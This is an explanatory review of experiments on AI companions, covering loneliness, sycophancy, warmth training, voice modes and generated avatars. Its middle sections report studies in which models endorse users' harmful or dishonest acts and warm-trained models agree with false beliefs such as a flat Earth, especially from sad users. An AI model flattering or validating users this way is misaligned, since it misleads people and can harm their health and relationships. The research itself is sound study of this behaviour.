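Feeling heard statistically explained more of the companion's advantage than ratings of its conversational competence did. This fits Reis and Shaver's view that closeness depends on feeling understood, although people who felt less lonely for some other reason might have rated the companion more kindly. Fifteen minutes with a bot that only converts units is also a weak comparison.

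In a third experiment, 314 people talked to the companion every day for a week, while 362 only reported how lonely they felt. On average, each chat lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7. But loneliness also fell in the comparison group, by about 1.4 points a day, which adds up over the week to more than the drop from a single chat. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily questions themselves supportive. Scores taken after each chat stayed below the comparison group's, but the gap did not widen, so there was no sign that the relief built up from day to day.

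According to the working paper's abstract, a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), more accurately describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". De Freitas still told Stanford Social Innovation Review that companions "can provide benefits characteristic of social bonds". His experiments support this claim for brief relief from loneliness, but they don't test the longer-lasting benefits of friendship.

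### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested something closer to that at the University of British Columbia (UBC). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial, which followed 296 first-semester students for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each student to text another first-year student they didn't know, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal.

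The team gave Sam a memory, a student's way of writing and instructions to behave like a perfect, non-judgmental roommate, Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*. Students sent Sam about as many messages as other students sent their human partners. But loneliness fell by around 9% in the human pairs and by around 2% with either Sam or the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam left students in a less negative mood than the journal did.

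Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Students showed less empathy to Sam than to each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Another possible explanation is that a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can become a friend in person and introduce them to other people. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers. Some of the human pairs had also swapped contact details and moved their conversations elsewhere.

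A trial with a commercial app found no lasting effect either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Replika users who saw the app as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with other people. However, the scale counted helpful and harmful effects alike, and the researchers did not randomise how humanlike people found the app.

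### Why the results are compatible

These experiments seem to disagree about whether companions help with loneliness, but they measured it at different times and against different alternatives:

| Experiment | Comparison | When researchers measured loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Before and after a chat | Within minutes | Lower after the companion |
| UBC | Chatbot, student or journal | After two weeks | Lower only with the student |
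| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Over three weeks | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI | After four weeks | No clear difference in social health, which includes loneliness |

All four results make sense if a warm chat eases loneliness only temporarily. Li calls this a "digital painkiller". The relief could also give people a reason to come back, which would help explain why Kirk's participants wanted more companionship even though their health had not improved.

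Part of the short-term effect may come from participants being polite or guessing what the researchers hope to hear. Someone asked to rate their loneliness after 15 minutes with a caring chatbot can probably tell which answer is wanted. De Freitas and colleagues repeated the experiment without asking about loneliness beforehand and still found a gap of 11 points between the companion and the limited bot. This removed one clue to the study's purpose, but participants still had to rate their loneliness afterward. Sam's users also had lower negative mood, which makes it less likely that the relief is entirely an artefact.

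Dunn notes that university students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might do more for isolated groups such as some elderly adults. None of these trials specifically recruited isolated people. For them, a few minutes of relief each day might be worthwhile even without lasting benefits, as long as the companion doesn't make them feel less need to seek human company.

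## Experiments on sycophantic replies

Kirk's trial could not separate the effects of agreement from those of warmth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied agreement directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side, then ran three experiments on how this affects people in a conflict with someone they know.

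### How often models take the user's side

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Cheng and colleagues looked at whether it approved of something the user had done or planned to do:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that approve}}{\text{replies that approve} + \text{replies that disapprove}}$$

On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for human answers. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the author's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models' rate on ordinary advice was more than twice the human one, so the paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans",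 seems to be a gap in percentage points.

The measure excludes replies that take no clear side, which were the majority. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the underlying counts. Of all GPT-4o's replies to the advice questions, 19% openly approved of what the user had done, compared with 12% of the human answers, a much smaller gap than the measure shows.

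### Hearing that you were right

In the first experiment, 804 US adults imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, as Reddit users had. The reply sounded either friendly or machine-like. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and answered questions.

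Another 800 people described a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply, on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
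| Feels in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | -1.45 | -0.49 |
| Would use the AI again for similar questions | +0.54 | +0.61 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity ("moral trust") | +0.29 | +0.45 |

People changed their minds less about their own conflicts than about imagined ones, presumably because they already had a view. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault in the messages they wrote, compared with 75% of the others.

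The gains in trust are modest, but they fit the definition of unearned trust well. Cheng and colleagues decided whether each version would side with the user before anyone described a conflict, so the sycophantic version would have agreed with anybody. Its agreement did not indicate whether the user had behaved well, yet people still rated it as more competent and more honest than the version that disagreed.

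However, some of the gap may come from people disliking the critical chatbot. Like the sycophantic version, it had its verdict fixed in advance, and it found users morally in the wrong whatever they told it. The study had no neutral group because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Since the live chats concerned ambiguous conflicts, nobody knows how many participants owed someone an apology.

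In a further experiment with 801 people, participants who believed that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it. But sycophantic replies shifted both groups' sense of being in the right, and their willingness to repair the relationship, by about the same amount.

### What a friendly style adds

Companion apps combine agreement with a friendly, humanlike manner, so it matters whether the two reinforce each other. The regression table in the preprint makes it possible to work this out for the imagined dilemmas. For people's intention to return, the equation is:

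$$\text{return} = a + 0.83S + 0.23F - 0.57SF$$

$S$ stands for a sycophantic reply, $F$ for a friendly style and $a$ for the average score after a machine-like reply that disagrees. The last term, the interaction, measures how much the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

What 0.83 means depends on how the researchers coded the conditions. If they used 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", it is the effect of sycophancy in the machine-like style only. If they used +½ and -½, it is the average effect across both styles. The preprint also reports the raw averages, which settle the question. Sycophancy raised return intention by 0.54 across both styles, and codes of 0 and 1 predict almost exactly that (0.83 minus half of 0.57). The same check works for moral trust, where the coefficients are 0.61, 0.41 and -0.63. Adding up the terms gives each group's score relative to the machine-like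 reply that disagreed:

| Reply | Return intention | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like, disagrees | 0 | 0 |
| Machine-like, agrees | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Friendly, disagrees | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Friendly, agrees | +0.49 | +0.39 |

If the two effects had added up, the friendly reply that agreed would have scored 1.06 for return intention and 1.02 for moral trust. It scored less than half of that, and lower than the machine-like reply that agreed. Among friendly replies, agreeing raised return intention by only 0.26, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero given the preprint's standard errors. It lowered moral trust by 0.02.

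These interaction estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for return intention runs from -1.14 to almost zero, and only the interaction on moral trust is significant in the journal version after correction for the number of tests. The journal version reports that interaction as -0.57, which appears to be the preprint's figure for return intention. Agreement also raised moral trust in the live chats, where both versions of the chatbot had a polite and empathic tone, so a kind manner doesn't always cancel the effect.

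Agreement still made people feel more in the right when the style was friendly, by 2.00 points compared with 2.07 in the machine-like style. If this holds for companion apps, an agreeable companion could change how users see a quarrel even if agreeing with them doesn't make them trust it more.

One explanation is that a friendly manner makes criticism easier to trust. In the pregnancy dilemma, the friendly reply that disagreed opened by stressing the importance of honesty, "as a friend would". The moral trust scale measures how truthful and genuine the AI seems, so this reply was well suited to scoring highly. The result also fits the prediction from Reis and Shaver's theory that people can feel cared for by someone who disagrees with them.

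Agreement may also look insincere when it comes with too much warmth. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept a balanced view or moved towards theirs. When the chatbot had a neutral tone, moving towards their view made it seem more authentic and raised trust, but when it also paid them compliments, the same shift made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. Agreement without compliments may therefore gain unearned trust more effectively, and it is also harder for users to notice.

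### When flattery fails

Other experiments also suggest that flattery can backfire. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, tested a chatbot that went along with factual errors. Participants relied on the sycophantic chatbot only 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell during the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. People may have found the errors easier to spot than a biased verdict on a family argument, which has no answer to look up.

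*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. Higher scores on some parts of the scale were associated with lower trust, and higher scores on another part with higher trust, so a single sycophancy score can hide effects that cancel out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions about ChatGPT's flattery. About 9% of the discussions raised serious concerns, such as the validation of harmful thoughts, but only 1.3% reported a loss of trust.

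Making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic may also gain a company very little. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an unmodified GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They randomly assigned each of 398 people to one of the four versions; 200 discussed policy questions with it, and the other 198 got its feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the unmodified one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version clearly higher than the unmodified one.

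This could be because the unmodified model was already quite agreeable. On one test it adopted the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could also have missed a small difference.

The researchers also tested how often each version ended up with the correct answer when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong one. The objective version did so 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. People had trusted the least reliable version about as much as the unmodified one, and trusted the most reliable version less. They had little chance to notice the difference in reliability because the questions they discussed, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, had no correct answer, as is the case in most conversations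 with a companion.

The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were, so an unreliable chatbot doesn't necessarily do damage in every task.

### Training a model to be warm

Naveed and Fain told the sycophantic versions in their study to agree. A companion developer may want only a caring tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such a tone alone makes a model less reliable.

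Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies to make them warmer. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

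The warm models made more mistakes on all four. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates. (The abstract's "10 to 30" points describes the worse cases better than the average.)

The researchers also added personal remarks to the same questions. In one example, the user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

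| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

(These figures come from separate regressions, one of which puts the first row at 6.8 points.)

Expressions of sadness widened the gap most, which is worrying for companion apps because many people open them when they feel low. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. A wider gap after expressions of closeness would have been a more direct sign of trouble for these apps, though a single friendly sentence is a poor proxy for a long relationship.

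Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and, apart from the smallest model, broad knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company that ran only these tests would probably miss the problem.

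Many companion apps create warmth through a written persona instead of extra training. When Ibrahim and her co-authors tried this with three models, accuracy usually fell less than it did with extra training, and the results were less consistent. But when the user stated a false belief, the accuracy of two of the models still fell by up to 12 and 14 points.

The experiment measured accuracy, not trust, so it doesn't show that people trust the warm versions more. Kirk's participants found warm models more engaging than cold ones and no less helpful, but that study used a different model and didn't test its accuracy. Together, the two studies make it plausible that warmth makes models less reliable without users noticing. If so, the same level of trust would be less justified in a warm model than in a cold one.

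### Warning people about it

If misplaced trust made sycophancy persuasive, telling people about the sycophancy should weaken its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) with 2,610 people, who all discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, a third saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

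The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The sycophancy warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and the intention to return by 0.15. But people who saw it felt about as much in the right as those who saw no label, and were no more willing to make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for, which may be why the warning had so little effect. Given the confidence intervals, the warning could still have slightly reduced how much people felt in the right, by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

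This complicates the senators' account, in which trust leads to harm, because the chatbot kept most or all of its influence over people who trusted it less after being given a reason to. Similarly, a person can feel vindicated by a friend they know always takes their side.

### Three weeks of agreement

Lujain Ibrahim also led the longest experiment on sycophancy, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

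This study had the neutral comparison that Cheng's experiments lacked. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second model removed any validating language that remained. Compared with people who used it:

- Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood by the AI, and this feeling grew faster over the three weeks, even though the AI had no memory of earlier chats.
- They became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale.
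- They were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, with an average of 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.
- They reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice.

The effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction were each about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. The sycophantic version did not lead people to spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble, and emotional wellbeing did not differ. The drop in social satisfaction came from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

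Two further results suggest that the harsh comparison made Cheng's effects look larger. Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not more than those who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version. Neither result concerns willingness to apologise, so Cheng's finding could still hold in a comparison with a neutral chatbot, probably with a smaller effect.

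The team also let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, well above the third expected by chance, though nearly half preferred a chatbot that didn't simply take their side. People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity. Users chose the sycophantic version mainly for how it made them feel, which looks more like the start of a bond than trust in the AI's judgement.

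### Comfort without endorsement

If a user has shouted at their sister for arriving late, the reply "It hurts to feel like an afterthought" comforts the user, while "You had every right to shout at her" endorses the shouting.

In Cheng's live chats, both versions had instructions to be empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. The shift in people's judgement therefore came mostly from endorsement rather than comfort. The two are harder to separate in the three-week study, because removing validating language from the neutral version also removed some of the comfort. Its results on feeling understood may reflect comfort as much as endorsement.

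Developers could in principle keep replies comforting without the endorsement, and Cheng's results for friendly replies that disagreed suggest that they need not lose much of users' trust by doing so. This is harder in practice. In the warmth-training experiment, Ibrahim and her co-authors asked only for a warmer style with the same facts, but the models still learned to go along with more false beliefs. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but have not tested whether this works.

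### From assistants to companions

All of these experiments used general-purpose models rather than commercial companion apps. The warmth-training result probably applies best to companion apps, because it concerns the model itself and the apps' developers can use much the same training method. The amount of harm depends on how often users raise facts that matter. A wrong answer about the capital of France does little harm. Agreeing with a sad user who has misunderstood their medication could do much more, and the warm models did worst with users who were both sad and mistaken.

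The findings on conflicts are harder to apply to companion apps. Cheng and her colleagues measured intentions straight after one conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. A user might tell a companion about conflicts with the same person for months, so the companion's influence could build up, or the user could learn to discount its opinion. The companion also remembers earlier quarrels, which might make its agreement seem better informed than a stranger's. But many users talk to fictional characters, and they may not take a character's relationship advice very seriously.

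Trust is the effect least certain to carry over to companion apps. In Cheng's friendly condition, the one most like a companion, agreement had little or no effect on trust. The senators' argument also depends on that trust leading people to disclose more. Neither Cheng's experiments nor the three-week study measured self-disclosure as a main outcome, so they did not test whether agreeable replies lead people to confide more.

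## Experiments on voice calls and generated pictures

The experiments on warmth and agreement used typed conversations. On a call, a companion can also sound pleased to hear from the user, and a companion that sends selfies appears to have a face. Researchers have tested voice in one large trial but have studied pictures much less.

### What a voice adds and how software produces it

Speech adds timing, tone and sounds that aren't words. "I'm fine" can sound cheerful or close to tears, a laugh can mark a remark as a joke, and a long pause before "yes" can mean "no". Listeners also murmur "mm-hm" to show that they are following. People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so a slow reply can sound reluctant.

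Older voice systems lose most of what a user's tone of voice conveys. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode, in which one program turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read the reply aloud. The language model received only the transcript, in which a tearful "I'm fine" was identical to a cheerful one.

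Advanced Voice Mode instead uses a single model that takes in and produces sound. Broadly, such models represent short slices of audio as codes and predict the next codes, much as a text model predicts the next words. The model can therefore respond to tone and laughter in the user's voice and produce them in its reply.

Turn-taking is harder, because a system that waits for silence may interrupt a user who has only paused to think. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens and talks at the same time, which helps it handle interruptions and murmurs. The large trial of voice took place before this release, so its participants talked to a system that was worse at turn-taking than those callers can use now.

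### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The trial ran for 28 days, and 981 US adults completed it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the main results. The MIT Media Lab ran it with OpenAI, whose staff co-wrote the paper and whose GPT-4o model the participants used. The researchers asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of three modes:

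- **Text**: ordinary ChatGPT, with voice switched off.
- **Neutral voice**: Advanced Voice Mode, with instructions to be "formal, composed, and efficient".
- **Engaging voice**: the same system, with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions.

They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Others received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combining the three modes with the three conversation types gave nine groups of about 109 people each.

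Questionnaires measured four outcomes. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4. Socialising, from 0 to 5, reflected how many relatives and friends people had been in touch with or could turn to. Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, was people's average agreement with five statements, including "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". Problematic use, also from 1 to 5, covered signs such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down.

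People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. That is about 42% longer with the engaging voice than with text, though some of the difference may come from how the researchers estimated time. They counted the full time between two messages if it was less than a minute, but only 15 seconds otherwise, so most of the time someone spent typing a two-minute message would go uncounted. The text group's average was below the five minutes everyone was supposed to spend, which also suggests undercounting. Hearing a reply also usually takes longer than reading it, so the extra minutes may not reflect greater interest.

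The main results come from a regression that adjusts for time spent, age, gender and each person's earlier score on the same outcome. In the table, the voice columns compare voice users with text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation (SD) more daily time.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | One SD more time |
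|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | -0.040 | -0.034 | +0.034 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | -0.054 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | -0.074 | -0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | -0.029 | -0.041 | +0.040 |

For the same amount of time spent, voice users were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users. These differences are small. A drop of 0.114 in dependence is equivalent to just over half the group answering one point lower on one of the five statements. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week.

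### Less dependence per minute, but more minutes

Voice users were less dependent than other users who spent the same amount of time, but they also spent more time, and more time was associated with more dependence. Both estimates need to be in the same units to show which matters more.

It would be easy to read the 0.106 as an effect per minute, since the paper's graphs show time in minutes. But the regression used standardised time, so the 0.106 goes with one SD. The paper doesn't give the SD, but the confidence intervals in its comparison of the three modes imply that it was about 2.7 minutes. For the engaging voice compared with text, the net difference in dependence is then:

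$$-0.114 + \frac{6.16 - 4.35}{2.7} \times 0.106 \approx -0.114 + 0.071 = -0.043$$

The extra time cancels a little under two-thirds of the apparent benefit. The same calculation for the neutral voice gives about -0.03. Misreading the coefficient as an effect per minute would give +0.08 for the engaging voice and wrongly suggest that voice made people more dependent rather than less.

A more serious problem with the equal-time comparison is that voice itself changed how long people chatted, so voice and text users with equal chat times may differ even though random assignment made the two groups alike at the start. Suppose, hypothetically, that voice adds two minutes to everyone's daily chat but has no effect on dependence, and that keener people chat longer and become more dependent. A voice user who chats for six minutes would have chatted for only four with text, and so was less keen to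 begin with than a text user who chats for six. Comparing the two would make voice seem to reduce dependence when it has no effect.

Hamada and Gu make the general point that randomised groups are no longer comparable after adjusting for something the treatment has changed. Voice may still have a benefit at equal time, but the trial can't establish it through this kind of adjustment.

The net figure of -0.043 is easier to interpret. If an ordinary regression leaves out time but is otherwise unchanged, its estimate for voice equals the difference at equal time plus the part that comes from extra time. The net figure is therefore close to a plain comparison of the groups as assigned.

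This estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. The regression's degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations treated as independent) are 4,896, five times the number of participants. This suggests that the researchers entered each person's five weekly records as if they came from separate people. If so, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. With that correction, the engaging voice is still associated with less dependence when time spent is held equal, but the neutral voice isn't clearly, and neither voice has a clear effect on loneliness.

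Fang and colleagues also ran a mixed-effects model, which accounts for repeated measurements from the same person. In that model, neither voice had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, even after adjusting for time. Hamada and Gu write that a four-week trial of text and two voice modes, apparently this one, found no significant effect of mode on loneliness or socialising. Their summary seems fairer than the original abstract, which describes voice as initially beneficial.

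The abstract also reports that the benefits faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. By the paper's figures, the neutral voice's advantage in problematic use disappears at about eight minutes a day. But correcting the standard errors would make this result statistically unclear too, since it comes from the same regression. Participants also chose how long to chat, so heavy users of the neutral voice may have differed from the others from the start.

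The link between time spent and worse outcomes is better supported, since it also appears in the mixed-effects model, but causation could run in either direction. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of -0.09). Longer use also went with a larger drop in socialising (-0.22). Time spent could therefore account for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed (the square of -0.22).

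### What the trial leaves open

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Holidays or the time of year might have caused them instead. Guingrich and Graziano avoided this problem by giving their comparison group word games instead of Replika. According to De Freitas, a follow-up four weeks after a trial of that kind found the word games more habit-forming than the companion, which suggests that not every habit should be treated as attachment.

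The researchers also took their first measurement of dependence after a week of chatting, then adjusted for it. If a voice had made people more or less dependent in that first week, when novelty is strongest, the adjustment would have removed much of the effect.

Dropout is another concern, because random assignment keeps groups comparable only if similar people leave each one. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than two in five were included in the final analysis. Most of the others missed daily tasks or surveys, and the researchers also excluded 29 people who typed despite being assigned to use voice.

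This may not have happened for the conversation types. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* analyses the same 981 people, so it isn't independent evidence. Before the chats began, 31.6% of the people with personal topics said they would choose AI to discuss personal issues, compared with 20.2% of those with non-personal topics. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide between groups of this size.

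Over the month, the share of people choosing AI for personal issues rose to 43.2% in the group with personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the group that could talk about anything. It barely changed in the group with non-personal topics. Across all groups, the share choosing a human for personal issues fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both).

Yet in the main regression, personal topics were associated with slightly less emotional dependence than open conversation was. People can evidently come to prefer an AI for private matters without feeling that they couldn't cope if they lost it. A questionnaire about "unbearable emptiness" works well for identifying people in serious trouble, but it will miss a gradual change in whom someone talks to.

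Use was also modest. Even the heaviest participant averaged under 28 minutes a day, well below the 70 minutes reported for Talkie and Xingye. Of those who answered the question, 71.5% had never used a companion app, so most participants weren't the kind of user the senators were worried about.

### Speaking, typing and confiding

Fang and colleagues had a language model rate how much personal information, thought and feeling participants and ChatGPT each disclosed. Participants disclosed most when typing, the opposite of what would be expected if a voice creates intimacy and intimacy leads people to confide. In text, ChatGPT's level of disclosure was similar to the user's. Participants disclosed more overall to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but about the same amount of feeling.

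One likely reason is privacy, since people can type on a bus without anyone overhearing. In *Embodied Empathy* (2026), a small study of a therapy chatbot, 16 users liked having replies read aloud but gave lower ratings to speaking their own messages. Speaking also raised concerns about using the app in shared or public spaces. A companion app could instead let users type and hear the replies, a combination the MIT and OpenAI trial didn't test.

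The modes also differed in what ChatGPT said. Its messages showed empathy 47% of the time in text, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. It failed to notice that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 3% of messages in text, 14% with the engaging voice and 12% with the neutral voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that voice users may have been cut off before they could put their thoughts together. These figures come from classifiers, which make mistakes, but the differences are large enough that it is hard to attribute any effect to sound alone.

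The trial also had no text version with the engaging instructions, so it compared three combinations of wording, personality and sound. To isolate the effect of the voice, researchers would have to give one group a reply as text and another the same reply as speech.

One result about the voice's gender deserves a follow-up because companion apps let users choose a voice. The researchers randomly assigned one of two stock voices, one resembling a man and the other a woman. In an exploratory analysis, a voice of the opposite gender to the user's was associated with 0.17 points more loneliness and 0.16 points more dependence, larger differences than those between voice and text. But this was one of nearly 50 factors in the same regression, and some of them were opinions that people formed during the trial. The trial did not test cloned voices, in which software imitates a particular person from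 a recording. A clone of a dead parent or a former partner could affect someone very differently.

### Who uses voice when they can choose

OpenAI also analysed how people used voice on ChatGPT outside the trial. Phang and colleagues built classifiers that used a language model, rather than human readers, to check each conversation for details such as whether the user was seeking comfort or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name.

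In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most of these emotional signals appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned some participants to use voice, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. They infer that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which could explain the difference in the platform data.

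The difference might also arise because voice has stronger effects on people who want it, and a trial that assigns voice regardless of preference would dilute those effects. Nearly 70% of trial participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and some presumably disliked having to talk aloud every day. Among the heaviest tenth of trial users, the most common combination was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which is the closest to a call with a companion.

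To study heavy voice use, Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 people who spoke mostly English and had been among the 1,000 most active users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Most of them rarely or never triggered most of the emotional signals. In the top tenth, however, the signals appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, use became more emotional for only a small group, a change that an average across all users would hide.

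The team also surveyed 4,076 users, of whom 1,743 were heavy voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect distress if its voice or personality changed. Distress at losing a familiar voice is close to separation distress, though these users were only predicting how they would feel. The survey may have missed many people who used ChatGPT mainly for calls, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

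### How an app keeps the same face

An image generator typically starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that matches a written description. "A woman with red hair and freckles on a sofa" could describe thousands of faces, so the same words can produce a different woman each time. A companion whose face changed between selfies would be hard to believe in, and developers have several ways to keep the face consistent.

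- **Reusing the description and the noise.** The app repeats a detailed description of the face and begins from the same random noise. This is cheap, but the face tends to drift when the pose or the setting changes.
- **Using a reference portrait.** A second program turns one portrait into a list of numbers that captures the facial features. The generator uses these numbers along with a description of the new scene. An app can do the same with a photograph of a real person.
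- **Training on one character.** The developer trains a small add-on to the generator with a set of pictures of the companion, until a made-up name reliably produces that face. This usually gives a closer likeness but takes more work for each character, so it suits a small cast better than millions of characters that users have made.

To produce a selfie, the app combines the companion's fixed face with a new scene. If the user has just said good night, the language model might write "in bed, lamp on, sleepy smile", and the generator adds the usual face. Unlike a profile portrait, the picture seems to show what the companion is doing at that moment.

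### Experiments with avatars

The closest experiment to a study of companion pictures gave the chatbot an avatar, a picture that represents it on screen. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. They randomly assigned participants to see no picture, pick one of seven ready-made animals, or describe an avatar for an image generator to draw, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses".

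People who created an avatar reported more rapport than those who picked an animal, averaging 3.96 and 3.53 on a five-point scale. But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, so the abstract's statement that creating an avatar "boosted rapport" is true only in comparison with the ready-made animals. The animals may have been a bit off-putting, or people may have enjoyed designing something.

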